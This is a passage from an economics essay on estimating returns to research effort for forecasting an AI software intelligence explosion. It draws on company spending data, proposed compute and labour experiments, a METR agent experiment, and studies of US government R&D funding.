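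Even rough spending data can help forecasters, as OpenAI's figures show. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute at 59 percent of the total. The share rises to about 75 percent when they count only research staff but include their equity and a broader set of research costs. They average the two shares to get the two-thirds compute share used in their correction. With their growth rates, the labour return is about 0.40 if the compute share is 59 percent and 0.23 if it is 75 percent, so uncertainty about the share alone doesn't change their conclusion that the return is below 1.

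Company records would still miss research done elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, a design that draws heavily on computer vision research, and OpenAI often builds on academic work. Ho and Whitfill expect academic staff and computing power to have grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If so, including academic inputs would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But many academic papers contribute nothing to language models, so counting all academic research would also be wrong.

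Better records would also improve sector panels. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as training, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. Assuming the wrong ratio has little effect on a panel estimate if the actual ratio stayed constant, because the estimate depends on changes, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it did.

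### Experiments on AI research

Even complete records would only show what happened when staff and computing power grew together. Forecasting a software-only loop requires knowing what happens when research labour grows and the stock of chips doesn't. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Randomizing the budgets would keep a company's habit of giving its best teams the most chips from skewing the comparison.

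Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of research labour too. They accept that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. The cheapest version is to survey research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Three answers would be enough for a rough estimate. As an invented example, a manager might expect 1.2 times the progress from doubling researchers and 1.3 times from doubling computing power. The answer for doubling both then shows how well they substitute for each other:

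- about 1.56 times (1.2 × 1.3) implies an elasticity of substitution of one
- more than 1.56 times implies that they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the other
- less than 1.56 times implies that they are good substitutes

If the answer is 1.56, λ is ln(1.56)/ln(2) ≈ 0.64, and researchers contribute about 41 percent of research effort. Managers may be wrong, especially about quantities they have never had.

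None of these designs would measure β, because every team starts with the same technology. The experiment shows how the pace of progress depends on effort, but not how it changes as technology improves. Researchers could start from older algorithms instead, but they would already know many of the later discoveries, as would AI agents whose training data described them. Repeating the experiment over several years would avoid this problem, but a forecaster may not be able to wait that long. The practical way to estimate β is to combine a λ from experiments with an r from company records.

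In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. Interviews with human contributors suggested that their labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the returns to running more AI researchers currently diminish quickly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they are weak evidence of what newer models could do with larger budgets.

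Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran small experiments to test whether discoveries need large computers. The team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' results but has the same weakness, because companies with fast-growing supplies of chips have little reason to look for methods that work best with a small supply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI trying to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would have that reason, so it might find algorithms that human researchers never looked for.

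Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. If most software progress comes from data, an explosion is less likely unless AI can produce the data as well. They don't expect experiments to settle the debate, partly because testing whether a method works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which very few organisations can afford.

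### Evidence from public research funding

For the whole economy, the best new evidence comes from changes in government research budgets. Erdil and colleagues found only weak statistical evidence that research effort drives US TFP, and could not find a good enough instrument to test it. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, built such an instrument by classifying every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets that Congress approved for five federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They then isolated the changes that were largely unexpected and were not responses to the economy or the state of technology.

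In their quarterly data from 1948 to 2021, an unexpected rise in civilian research funding gradually raises business productivity, with clear effects after 8 to 15 years. Patents, science doctorates and the number of researchers also rise, as one would expect if the extra money produced new technology. A funding increase that raises the government's stock of past research by 1 percent eventually raises TFP by about 0.2 percent.

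Part of that gain comes from roads, schools and other public works, because state and local governments build more of them after research funding rises. After removing this contribution, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a direct effect of about 0.11 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.15. They calculate that government research accounts for about a fifth of postwar growth in business productivity.

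The 0.11 is not r, because it measures the response to government research alone. A rough conversion is possible if a dollar of government research adds as much to technology as a dollar of business research. Government research makes up about 51 percent of the total US research stock (6.6 percent of GDP against 6.3 percent for business). Raising the government stock by 1 percent therefore raises the total by 0.51 percent, and

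r ≈ 0.11/0.51 ≈ 0.22

The direct effect ranges from 0.09 to 0.18 depending on how fast research loses value, and the same conversion gives an r between about 0.18 and 0.35. The upper end assumes that research never loses value, as does the idea production function. The 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data falls within the range for r.

The agreement is encouraging, but the conversion depends heavily on its assumption. If government research is more productive per dollar than business research, perhaps because more of it is basic science, r for research as a whole is lower. If American productivity also depends on foreign research, US government spending is a smaller share of the relevant total, and r is higher.

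Fieldhouse and Mertens also report that civilian government research earned a return of 140 to 210 percent a year. The return is high mostly because the stock of civilian research capital is small, averaging 3.9 percent of GDP. A 1 percent increase in that stock raises productivity by about 0.06 percent, so each extra dollar adds about 0.06/0.039 ≈ $1.50 to yearly output. A country can therefore get a very high return on a small research budget even when r is low and each doubling of research raises technology by only 15 or 20 percent.

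Much of the estimate's precision comes from the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the space race caused huge changes in research budgets. Without those years, the effect is only marginally significant. Leaving out NASA's funding for the whole period barely changes the estimate in the simplest version, but makes it far less certain in the version that treats civilian and military research separately. Fieldhouse and Mertens can't tell whether the effect of military research is positive or negative, but Moretti and colleagues (2025) find that it raises private research and productivity in a group of rich countries.

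Other studies support the general finding using different methods. Dyèvre (2024) follows individual firms and uses differences in how readily patent examiners approve applications. He attributes about a third of the postwar slowdown in US productivity growth to falling government research spending, compared with a fifth to a quarter in Fieldhouse and Mertens. Studies of single programmes often make cleaner comparisons, but *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* cautions that one programme may not represent public research as a whole.

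These studies are much better evidence that more research raises productivity. But they don't separate λ from β, because a delay of 8 to 15 years could reflect the time firms take to adopt new technology as well as the difficulty of finding it. The budget changes were also small compared with what full automation would bring, and they paid for people, laboratories and equipment together.

AI research may soon have its own natural experiments. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*. If some companies end up with less computing power than planned, for reasons unrelated to their research, economists could compare their later progress with that of companies whose data centres opened on time. They would need the companies' own records of staff, computing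 power and algorithmic efficiency.
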